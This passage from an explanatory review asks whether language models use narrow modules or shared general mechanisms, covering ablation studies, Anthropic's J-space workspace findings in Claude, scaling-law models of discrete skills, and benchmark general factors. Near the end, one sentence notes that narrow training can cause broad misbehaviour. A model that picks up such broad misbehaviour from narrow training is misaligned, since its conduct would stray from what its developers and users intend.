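They also suggest that larger models concentrate skills in fewer heads, but the trend is unclear. Disabling five maths heads lowered the score by 32 points in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 60 in the 7-billion one and 23 in the 14-billion one.

An effect of a test's format can also be mistaken for an effect of its subject. In two smaller Llama models, disabling one attention head reduced scores to the level of guessing on both a test of hazardous knowledge and MMLU, the broad test of school and professional subjects. Scores on other general tests hardly changed. The head seems to help with multiple-choice questions about knowledge, whatever the subject. Several of Han and colleagues' tasks within a domain share a prompt template, which could account for some of the overlap between them.

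### Grammar and reasoning

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) distinguishes formal linguistic competence, such as getting grammar and word forms right, from functional competence, such as using language to reason or recall facts. In people, the brain's language network handles formal but not functional competence.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle looked for the same division in five models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. They found circuits for five formal tasks, such as making verbs agree with subjects, and five functional ones, such as naming capitals or tracking which object is in which box. Each circuit was large enough to recover at least 85% of the model's performance.

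The circuits gave little sign of a single language network. The median overlap, counted in connections, was 0.15 between formal tasks, 0.11 between functional tasks and 0.11 between the two groups. Every circuit included all of the model's MLP blocks. When the researchers removed the connections that all the circuits shared, the circuits shrank by at least half, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

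Hanna and colleagues got a different result when they tested whether one task's circuit could do another task. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between a formal task and a functional one. These figures are all low, so a circuit for one task usually can't do another. Still, the tasks fell into separate formal and functional groups, especially when the researchers built circuits from components or neurons. In the version published in 2026, they conclude that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, though each task may not need all of them.

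Han and colleagues found a much clearer language module, perhaps partly because their language tasks were more alike. Five of the eight tasks test agreement, and three of those concern words like "this" and "those". *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) also reports shared units for different kinds of agreement. A model could have a mechanism for agreement without one for language as a whole.

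The evidence for a broad formal-reasoning module is also mixed. In Llama-3 8B, Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits for arithmetic and for choosing a later year did not overlap especially much. This is a reason to doubt that all tasks with numbers or logic use one mechanism, but it doesn't refute Han and colleagues' result, because Hanna and colleagues used smaller models and counted connections.

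### Separate directions in shared neurons

Even if every neuron responds to both grammar and meaning, the model may represent them along separate directions. Disabling any neuron would then damage both, but removing the directions for grammar would damage only grammar.

Saha and colleagues tested this idea in small recurrent networks, an older design that processes its input step by step. Each network had 256 units and learned 11 simple tasks. The researchers measured dissociation with the index

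D = max(0, min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂))

where s₁ and s₂ are the accuracy lost on the two tasks they meant to damage, and c₁ and c₂ are the losses on the tasks they meant to spare. If the intended losses are 0.6 and 0.5 and the unintended ones are 0.1 and 0.2, then D is 0.3.

In one pair of tasks, the first was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the second was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. In one type of network, disabling the neurons that seemed most specialised gave a D of 0. Removing sets of directions instead gave a D of 0.37 when the sets had to be perpendicular and 0.47 when they didn't. The network therefore had a double dissociation that testing individual neurons would not have revealed.

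For language models, the evidence is less direct. Saha and colleagues looked for separate directions for grammar and meaning in GPT-2 XL and two small Pythia models, then used each set to find sentences similar to a given one. In one model, the meaning directions found the right grammatical match only about 6% as often as the grammar directions did. When the researchers instead sorted individual neurons into two groups, the meaning neurons found it 67% as often as the grammar neurons did.

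But they didn't test how the models behave with these directions removed. The results show that information about grammar and meaning is separable, but not that the models use it in separate computations.

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to find modules without choosing the tasks in advance. Their algorithm sorts neurons and texts into groups, so that each group of neurons is strongly active on its own group of texts. It tries to maximise the product of the average activation within groups and a measure of how large and evenly sized the groups are.

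This grouping can show which neurons tend to be active together, but not that the model is modular. The algorithm puts every neuron in exactly one group, and the researchers choose the number of groups, so it would divide any network into five separate "modules" if they asked for five. Its score can't determine the right number of groups either. In the smallest model, the score fell from 31.4 with five groups to 4.4 with 20, mainly because the size measure shrinks roughly with the square of the number of groups.

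### Would separation prevent interference?

One explanation for specialisation in the brain is that it saves energy, because fewer neurons are active at once if each kind of task uses a separate set. Han and colleagues point out that this can't explain specialisation in language models, because training doesn't penalise a model for having more active neurons.

They suggest instead that separation prevents interference. To predict the last page of a detective novel, a model may have to work out who could have committed the crime, what each suspect wanted and whether a bullet could have come through the window. If it used the same neurons for all of this, the representations could get mixed up. Training that improved its understanding of physics might also damage its understanding of motives.

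This is plausible, and it resembles the earlier argument that two tasks should share weights unless they need different values. But it doesn't explain why the separation should be between neurons, since separate directions in shared neurons could also keep representations apart. Models also don't always avoid interference. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that a model's judgments of truth affected its judgments of validity.

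Han and colleagues go further and suggest that modularity may be a general principle of intelligent systems. They compare the similarity between brains and models to the way bats and whales separately evolved echolocation. However, language models learn from text people wrote, so they are not independent of human minds the way bats are of whales. The researchers also chose their tasks to match four known brain networks, so the tasks could show whether models have similar divisions but were unlikely to reveal divisions that the brain doesn't have.

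Researchers could test the interference explanation more directly by training one model on text that often requires physical and social reasoning together, and another on text that requires the same amount of each but rarely both at once. If interference during processing causes the separation, the first model should separate the two kinds of reasoning more than the second does.

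## Evidence for a shared workspace inside Claude

A model that handles physics and people's motives with different neurons still has to answer questions that involve both. Brains have the same problem, and the best-known account of how they solve it is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that run in parallel and mostly in isolation. At any moment, a little of their information enters a shared workspace, where all the others can use it. If you notice a burning smell, for example, you can name it, remember the pan on the stove and decide to run downstairs. *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) calls the specialised processes modules without committing to a strict definition, so they needn't have Fodor's nine marks.

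Carruthers used the workspace to explain how modules could reason together without a general reasoner. In his account, the language module combines the outputs of other modules into a sentence, which the person silently rehearses as inner speech. The brain then broadcasts that sentence to all the modules, much as if someone else had said it. Each module draws whatever conclusions it can, and these go into the next sentence. Suppose one module works out that a bridge has flooded and another that Ana is driving home that way. The language module can combine these into "Ana is heading for a flooded bridge." After the broadcast, a module for understanding other minds can infer that she doesn't know, and a planning module can form a plan to phone her, even if no module understands both floods and people.

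If language models work in a similar way, they should have a small set of representations that many separate processes use. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic report finding such a set, which they call the J-space, in Claude. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compare the J-space's contents to the thoughts people have conscious access to, but take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

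### How the Jacobian lens works

People can usually put the contents of their workspace into words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for activations that make Claude more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. They took 1,000 prompts and calculated how a tiny change in the residual stream at one layer would change the stream at the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. Averaging the results gives one matrix for each layer l:

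J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h(l, t) is the stream at layer l and position t. Mathematicians call a matrix of such rates of change a Jacobian, so the method is the Jacobian lens. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J(l), rescale the result, and multiply that by W, the matrix the model uses to turn its final stream into a score for every token:

scores = W × norm(J(l) × h)

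The highest-scoring tokens form a readable list. The averaging matters because a representation of a spider might promote "eight" in a question about legs and "web" in a question about homes. Over many prompts these effects mostly cancel out, leaving the tendency to say "spider".

Every token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. The J-space consists of the activations that combine a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. Without that limit, almost any activation might be in the J-space, because there are more tokens than dimensions.

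The J-space seems to act as a workspace only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. In earlier layers the lists are mostly noise, and in later layers they mostly show the next token. Within this range, about 25 directions are typically active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

The J-space holds even fewer separate ideas at a time. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at a time, and one or two at any single layer. When the words all came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were in the J-space by the time Claude had read the first few. Claude was probably representing the category rather than each word.

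### Changing what Claude is thinking of

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude can report what is in the J-space, control it on request, reason with it, and use one representation for many tasks. They also tested whether routine processing can happen without it.

To test reporting, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the J-space just before Claude gave it as the answer. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, Claude answered "Rugby".

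The researchers tested reasoning with two-step questions such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-space contained "spider", although that word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

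Other representations of the same concept might work equally well, so the researchers also built a fuller representation of each concept by a different method. They split each representation into the parts inside and outside the J-space, then swapped each part separately.

| Experiment | Share of the variance inside the J-space | Success when swapping that part | Success when swapping the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
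| Naming an item it has thought of | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Two-step questions | 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

In the first row, success means that the new item was among Claude's five most likely answers, and in the second row, that the new answer was the most likely one. The rest of the representation seems to affect Claude's answers mainly by putting the concept back into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this, the effect disappeared in the first experiment and the success rate fell to 6% in the second.

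Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, so Claude seems to use the concept before it has worked out the answer. This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction simply contains some of the "8" direction.

Claude also has some control over the J-space. When asked to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, Claude wrote only the sentence, but "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the J-space. When Claude was told to ignore a topic, it represented the topic less often than when told to think about it, but more often than when nobody had mentioned it.

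### One France for several questions

The most direct test of the workspace idea is whether different processes can use the same representation. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "France is on the continent of", then swapped the representation of France for that of China in the middle layers. The swap exchanges the amounts of the residual stream along the France and China directions, so 4 units along France and 0.5 along China become 0.5 and 4. Everything at right angles to both directions stays the same.

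The researchers made the same swap for every question. Claude then gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research. Anthropic argues that the swap would have changed at most one answer if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

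France is one of the better cases, though. In a wider test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101 (53%). The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words.

Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space. Claude may handle small numbers elsewhere, or it may represent them in directions that the lens doesn't find. The swap may also sometimes come too late. Geva, Bastings and colleagues found that early MLP blocks add many facts about a subject as soon as the model has read its name, so the answer may already be in the residual stream before the researchers swap the subject.

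### Work that bypasses the J-space

Claude can use the same information with or without the J-space, depending on the task. Gurnee and colleagues showed it passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still spot a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The results were similar across eight passages.

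A second experiment used text with lines of roughly equal length. To continue it, Claude has to track how many characters are in a line, but no numbers appeared in the J-space while it did so. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65, but didn't change where Claude broke its lines.

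*J-Space* (2026) interprets the Spanish result as two routes for using one fact. The route that continues the text looks encapsulated in Fodor's sense, since "French" in the J-space doesn't affect it. This is only suggestive, because the Spanish words are still in the prompt, and the route may be able to use the J-space but give more weight to the text.

The line-length result fits Fodor's idea of limited central access less well, because Claude could bring the character count into the J-space when a question required it.

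### Removing the J-space

To find out what Claude can do without the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed its ten most active directions at every position, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for any token already among the model's ten most likely outputs, so that the removal wouldn't simply block the answer. They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks.

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
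|---|---|
| Little or none, even over the widest range of layers | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects, finding an answer in a passage, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English, classifying sentiment, picking the odd one out |
| Scores well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, trivia questions, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, summarising, translating, writing sonnets |
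| Depends on how the model answers | School maths problems, which survived much better when the model wrote out its working |

The widest ablation reduced Claude's accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but most of its predictions on ordinary text changed much less. When they did change, Claude usually predicted something plausible but too generic, as though information about the topic or setting were missing.

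Anthropic's summary lists simple recall among the abilities that survive, but the results for recall are mixed. Claude could still choose a fact from a list or find it in a passage, but it did much worse on trivia questions, where it had to produce the fact. Trivia questions often describe something indirectly, so some of them may involve two steps. The results for grammar are clearer. Claude could still judge whether sentences were grammatical and write fluently, though its translations and sonnets weren't good.

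Most of the tasks that survived the ablation also have short answers that the prompt supplies, while most of those that failed require new text. The ablation might therefore partly interfere with producing words. The maths results suggest this isn't the full explanation, because writing more text made the model more robust. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that written working replaces the J-space by keeping intermediate results in the text. Claude also comes closest to Carruthers's cycle here, since it forms a sentence and then uses it as input for the next step.

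### Is it a workspace, or just what Claude can say?

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the neuroscientific version of workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the J-space a landmark finding because it gives them a concrete, testable version of their theory. They also note that it emerged in training without anyone designing it. But in their first draft, they objected that the research hadn't shown ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters the human workspace.

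Gurnee and colleagues then tested this with sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a blend of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the activation changed gradually as they changed the blend. From about the layer where the workspace begins, the activation stayed close to its value for one country, then switched abruptly to its value for the other.

Another experiment that followed from the exchange used passages that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it. Claude had to either name the concept or give a different one from the same category. Removing the concept from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name it. But when Claude was supposed to give a different concept, it gave the implied one about five times as often. So those layers seem to help Claude override the obvious answer.

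Dehaene and Naccache also point out that the J-space uses directions in the same neurons that do everything else, whereas they expect the brain to have dedicated workspace neurons. A search for specialised neurons, like the one by Han and colleagues, could therefore miss the J-space completely.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much more critical. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), he argues that the J-space is little more than a measure of what the model is disposed to say. On this view, ignition is just the model settling on one reading of an ambiguous prompt. He also notes that the researchers chose the upper boundary of the workspace after seeing the data, which they acknowledge. He adds that a simpler method, the logit lens, which treats a middle layer as if it were the last, finds much of the same structure.

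These are good reasons to be careful with the word "workspace", but they matter less for the question of how Claude is organised. The definition of the lens doesn't guarantee that Claude will turn "ant" into 6 or continue in Spanish after the swap to French. Hoel himself accepts that the property the lens measures may be useful for multi-step reasoning.

The evidence that Claude broadcasts the contents of the J-space is more open to this kind of objection. Gurnee and colleagues found that MLP blocks in the workspace layers amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. They also found a small group of attention heads that copy these directions from one position to another. When they disabled those heads, Claude could identify a concept they had inserted only 9% of the time, down from 54%, but its most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions in ordinary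 text.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Butlin, Shiller and colleagues point out that the lens selects directions for their influence on later tokens, so their wide influence inside the model isn't surprising. They think the research strongly supports the claim that some representations are available for both report and reasoning. They are less convinced that these representations form a single system, because different representations might become available through different mechanisms.

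### Partial replication in open models

Camila Blank, Agam Bhatia and Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried to replicate the results on Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda writes in his commentary that they reproduced the core claims, but the results were mixed on the details.

Swapping directions had a weak effect on what Qwen reported, and instructions to think about something had a moderate effect. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the replication's questions were too easy, and that pairs such as France and Paris have closely related representations.

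The replication is therefore weakest on multi-step reasoning, which matters most for a theory of how specialised processes cooperate. The boundaries between layers were also less clear in Qwen, which had two or three overlapping bands where Sonnet 4.5 has one workspace. Hoel cites someone else's early analysis of open models, which found no sharp division into three stages. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the change is more gradual in some models and that their choice of layers makes it look sharper than it is.

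Nanda's group also found that when Qwen read an ambiguous sentence, the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". Pushing activations away from these tokens made the model less likely to notice puns or continue a rhyme, but removing them had little effect. If the finding holds up, the J-space can contain a representation of what to do next, similar to the function vectors that Todd and colleagues found, as well as the information to do it with.

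### A general mechanism or a shared format?

The J-space is a set of representations, so it can't by itself look up a capital or count an ant's legs. Nanda compares it to good code, in which the parts of a program exchange information in a standard form. If every part of the model represents France in the same way, none of them has to learn to translate between formats. The J-space is therefore a general format for exchanging results, but the mechanisms that use it could still be quite narrow.

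Mental arithmetic fits this description. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the results of the three steps, 21, 42 and 49, reached the top of the lens's list in that order. They don't show how the model added 4 and 17. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the J-space, like Claude's account of how it adds, may not reflect the process that produced the answer.

A shared format requires some general mechanisms. The heads that copy J-space directions work on many kinds of content, as do the filter heads that Sharma and colleagues found. But copying "France" to where another process can use it is much simpler than reasoning about France.

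The evidence is less clear on whether the processes that use the J-space are specialists. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the rest of Claude consists of encapsulated modules, and the lens identifies information rather than the mechanisms that produce or use it. Claude might look up capitals and currencies with the same mechanism or with a separate one for each. Research on fact recall in older models found that different attention heads handle different relations, which slightly favours separate mechanisms.

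The ablation results fit the core-and-specialists view best, because losing the J-space mainly harms tasks that combine several steps and leaves many simpler abilities intact. But the core seems much more limited than the general reasoner Fodor had in mind, and closer to the shared space Carruthers proposed. Carruthers's workspace holds sentences, whose grammar shows how their parts fit together, whereas the lens gives only a list of words. It can show "spider", "legs" and "eight", but not that the spider has the legs, though Claude may represent such relations in a way the lens can't detect.

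The existence of a workspace also doesn't explain how the right information gets into it. The task clearly affects what enters. Claude continued a sentence with an adjective without the word "adjective" appearing in the J-space, but the word did appear when Claude was asked which part of speech came next. Gurnee and colleagues haven't found the mechanism that makes this selection, so Fodor's problem of relevance remains unsolved.

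## What training and benchmark scores reveal

Researchers can also look for signs of narrow or general mechanisms without examining a model's internals, by following the order in which a model learns its skills or by comparing the scores of many models on many tests. These methods cover far more tasks than circuit studies do, but they give less direct evidence about mechanisms.

### A smooth curve from separate skills

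Larger models trained on more text have a lower average loss, and the loss falls smoothly enough for researchers to predict it with a power law. In a power law, every tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by the same factor. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that many separate skills could produce the same curve, so its smoothness does not by itself show that one general ability is gradually improving.

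"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that a network either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most useful skills first, and that how often skills are needed falls off as a power law from the most used to the least used. The paper calls these skills quanta, and a quantum could be anything from a single fact to an algorithm.

Rank the skills from most to least used. The share of tokens that need skill k is then

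p(k) = Z / k^(1+α)

where α sets how quickly the shares fall and Z makes them add up to 1. Suppose that each token needs exactly one skill, and that the loss on it is b before the model learns that skill and a afterwards. Once the model has learned the first n skills, its average loss is

L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

Replacing the sum with an integral gives a power law:

L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) × (Z/α) × n^(−α)

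With α = 1, a = 0 and b = 1, for example, the loss is 0.39 after one skill, 0.058 after ten, 0.0060 after a hundred and 0.00061 after a thousand. From ten skills onward, learning ten times as many cuts the loss to about a tenth, even though the model learned each skill all at once.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network ten times larger can hold ten times as many skills, so the loss above a falls with exponent α. If a network needs τ examples of a skill to learn it, then D examples are just enough for skill n when D × p(n) = τ. The number of skills learned therefore grows only as D^(1/(1+α)), so extra data helps less than extra parameters, and the loss falls with the smaller exponent α/(1+α). With α = 1, a network learns about three times as many skills from ten times the data.

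Michaud and colleagues tested this by training a small network on 500 artificial tasks. Each task was to determine whether three particular digits, out of 100 zeros and ones, included an odd number of ones. The network learned each task abruptly, roughly in order from most to least frequent, while its average loss fell smoothly.

Language models fit the theory less neatly. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. This could mean that most tokens need several skills, or that learning is gradual. The researchers also tried to find the skills by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how training on each one would change the model's weights. One group consisted of continuations of number sequences. The group sizes fell off as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24. The theory predicted 1.08, which is within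 the measurement's uncertainty of at least 0.2.

If the theory holds for language, models need an enormous number of skills. The Pythia models have an α of about 0.083, which implies that 54% of tokens need a skill outside the thousand most common, and 30% need one outside the million most common. That would be close to the narrow view, but the most common skills could still be very general. Induction heads form abruptly and help with almost any text, so they would count as a skill learned early. Other theories derive the same power law without any discrete skills, for example from the number of dimensions along which the data vary. The smooth curve alone therefore can't distinguish the narrow view from the general one.

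### Skills that compete and skills that build on others

The quantization model treats skills as independent, an assumption Michaud and colleagues list as a limitation. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that skills can compete during training. They trained a network on two unrelated tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the roughly ten times expected if the network learned the two independently. Rapid progress on the rare task began only once the network had mastered the common one.

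This happens because some optimisers use little more than the direction of each adjustment to the weights. A common task has a larger effect than a rare one on nearly every weight, so it determines nearly every direction until the network has learned it. In the simplest version, the Domino model, a network learns its skills one after another, and each takes the same time. The total time to learn the first n skills is therefore proportional to n, whereas in the quantization model the nth skill is complete after a time proportional to n^(1+α). With α = 1, the network completes the tenth skill after ten times as long as the first in the Domino model, and after a hundred times as long in the quantization model.

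The two models also make different predictions about scaling. In DeepMind's Chinchilla study of language models, loss fell with model size with an exponent of about 0.34. Given that value, the quantization model predicts an exponent of 0.25 for the amount of training, and the Domino model predicts 0.34. DeepMind's own estimate of 0.28 is closer to the quantization model's prediction, but a later reanalysis of the same data gave 0.37, which is closer to the Domino model's.

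In the Domino model, a network learns faster when its weights are divided into modules, one for each skill. If 100 skills share all the weights, learning them one by one takes 100 units of time. If each skill has its own hundredth of the weights, the network can learn them all at once in about 10 units. However, someone has to divide the weights beforehand, and nobody can list a language model's skills in advance. The model doesn't show that training would produce this division by itself.

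Skills can also build on one another. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a network on three tasks: determining whether the number of ones was odd in the first two digits, in the next two, and in all four together. The network began to learn the four-digit task just after it had mastered the two-digit ones. Learning took much longer when the researchers used four unrelated digits instead, so the network had apparently reused its first two skills, at least in part.

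A network may need broad training to learn a narrow skill. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) used a compound task involving 16 digits and four simpler tasks covering four digits each. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the compound one within two billion examples. None of the 40 trained on the compound task alone did. This could help explain why the best models for mathematics also know about Roman history and cookery. However, the researchers call their task fairly contrived. Broad training also doesn't necessarily produce a general mechanism, since the compound skill here probably consists of four narrow ones and a way to combine them.

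They also found that skills often don't have their own neurons. They trained networks on two families of these tasks, then removed as many neurons as they could while keeping the first family's compound skill recoverable with a little retraining. They could often partly restore the second family's skill too. How entangled the skills were depended on the network's random starting weights.

Researchers removed the neurons and other parts of Llama-3.2-1B that seemed to matter least for predicting Python code. After some retraining on Python, the model did no better than when parts were removed at random. The model doesn't seem to have a distinct set of Python neurons, or at least the researchers' simple scoring method couldn't find one. This is compatible with the specialised neurons that Han and colleagues found, because they tested their models without retraining, which could have repaired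 the damage.

Real language models show a milder form of dependence between skills. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked how models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters learned 91 simple tasks during training. Some tasks chained others together, such as changing "run" to "running" and then putting it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the model learned the chained task no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it learned the chained task before one of the parts, and in three cases before both. These exceptions suggest that models sometimes do a chained task directly rather than step by step, though some parts may just have been harder to test.

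The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The correlation was 0.87 even between a model trained on a lot of code and one trained mostly on ordinary language. But all four views can explain a shared order, because harder tasks would come later under any of them.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, revised the quantization model to include dependence. In their version, a network learns next whichever available skill has the highest

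priority = p / κ

where p is how often the data call for the skill and κ is how hard it is to learn, given what the network already knows. Computing x⁸ from scratch is hard, for example, but it is much easier for a network that can already square a number.

Minniti and colleagues' experiments on artificial tasks suggest that the data can determine whether the same network tends to reuse its skills or learn narrow mechanisms. When compound tasks were only slightly more common than the simpler ones they contained, the network learned the simpler ones first. When the compound tasks were five times as common, it learned most of the compound tasks first, apparently by a direct shortcut. This fits Li and Webb's finding that more varied data led to more abstract mechanisms. Minniti and colleagues haven't tested their theory on natural language.

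### One factor behind most benchmark scores

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that this is because people differ in a single general intelligence. Language models show the same pattern even more strongly.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared 591 models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, history and common sense. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, while the figure for people is usually 40% to 50%.

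*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reports a similar result from 77 models. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together about 97%.

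The general factor is weaker when the tests are more varied. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* drew on 39 benchmarks, and the first component captured about half the variation. Even so, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, not far below the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category.

Because benchmark scores correlate so strongly, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It is useful for comparing models, but it assumes a single scale, so it can't be evidence that models have a single ability.

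Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. Liu, Sun and colleagues cite one analysis that found three and another that found eight. In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues add that leaderboard scores contain a lot of measurement noise, so some differences between models may not reflect ability.

### How independent abilities can look general

In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson challenged Spearman's explanation by showing that many small, independent abilities could produce the same pattern. Suppose there are 1,000 abilities and each test draws on a random 400 of them. A person's score is the sum of their levels in those 400. On average, two tests have 40% of 400, or 160, abilities in common. If all the abilities vary equally and independently, the correlation between the tests is

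r = abilities in common / abilities per test = 160/400 = 0.4

If each test draws on a fraction f of N abilities, two tests share f²N of them on average, so their correlation is f²N/fN = f, regardless of the total number of abilities. With twelve tests that each draw on 40% of the abilities, the first component would capture (1 + 11 × 0.4)/12 = 45% of the variation. General intelligence is supposed to explain about as much of the variation in people, but nobody in this example has any general ability. To match the average correlation of 0.73 in language models, each test would have to draw on 73% of the abilities.

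Thomson's model is closer to the reuse view than to the narrow view, because tests with no abilities in common wouldn't correlate. But even completely separate mechanisms can produce a general factor if something else improves them all at once. In language models, training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) does this. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of compute.

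The quantization model shows how scores on different tests could correlate without any general mechanism. A network that has learned 10,000 skills will beat one that has learned 1,000 on almost any broad test, even if no two tests use the same skill. If compute explains three quarters of the variation in every score, and the rest is independent across tests, any two tests will have a correlation of 0.75.

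Comparing old models with new ones also raises the correlations between tests because, as Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task. When *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) removed the trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Most of the general factor remained, but some of it may reflect differences in compute, which can be large even among models released at the same time.

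Krakauer also subtracted the first component and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one. However, the subtraction itself produces an average of about −1/4 when five tests contribute almost equally to the component, so the average is weak evidence of specialised abilities.

A more basic problem is that these studies measure differences between models. If the same general mechanism worked equally well in every model, it would add nothing to the general factor, however many tasks depended on it. A general mechanism can therefore exist without a strong general factor, and vice versa.

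### Does training on one subject help with others?

Knowing whether improving one skill improves others would be more informative than benchmark scores, which would look much the same either way. Epoch AI describes both possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but customers want all of them, so developers do all the work and the scores still rise together.

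Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its data, which it calls "Claudiness". Claude models up to Opus 4 were better at agentic tasks than expected from their general level, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this hadn't made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is weak, because the component was barely distinguishable from noise. At most, it shows that any transfer from coding to advanced mathematics was limited. Coding and mathematics both counted positively towards the first component, mostly with similar weights.

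"Mathematics" may also be too broad a category. In Krakauer's data, with the trend over time removed, scores on school maths problems correlated at 0.90 with coding scores, but at only 0.47 with scores on graduate-level science questions. Competition maths scores correlated at 0.86 with the science scores. Perhaps school maths and simple programming both depend on carrying out steps reliably, while the harder tests depend more on finding the right steps. But 19 models are a small sample, and developers may have trained for both skills in each pair.

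Ruan and colleagues found that scores on standard tests could predict how well a model would act as an agent. A formula based only on weaker models accurately predicted GPT-4's performance. Programming ability mattered most in the prediction, which fits the idea that learning to program helps with planning and using tools. But developers who train models for programming may also train them for those skills.

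For a direct test, researchers would give several copies of one model the same amount of extra training, on mathematics, code or an unrelated subject, and then test all of them on tasks that none had practised. If the mathematics copy improved on legal reasoning, patching could show whether the training had strengthened components that both subjects use. The experiments with compound tasks come closest to this test, because the researchers controlled the training. The researchers found that training on the parts of a task helped with the whole task, as the reuse view predicts, but this doesn't show that it would help with anything else. Subject matter can be a poor guide to how far training transfers, though, since narrow training can even cause broad misbehaviour.

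### What solving an open problem shows

In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics. It can't have looked up the answer, because nobody knew it. There are far too many possible arguments for a model to try them all, so something in it must direct it towards promising ideas. This weakens the reply Fodor might have made about attention, that a system trained on existing text would find only the kinds of connection people had already written down.

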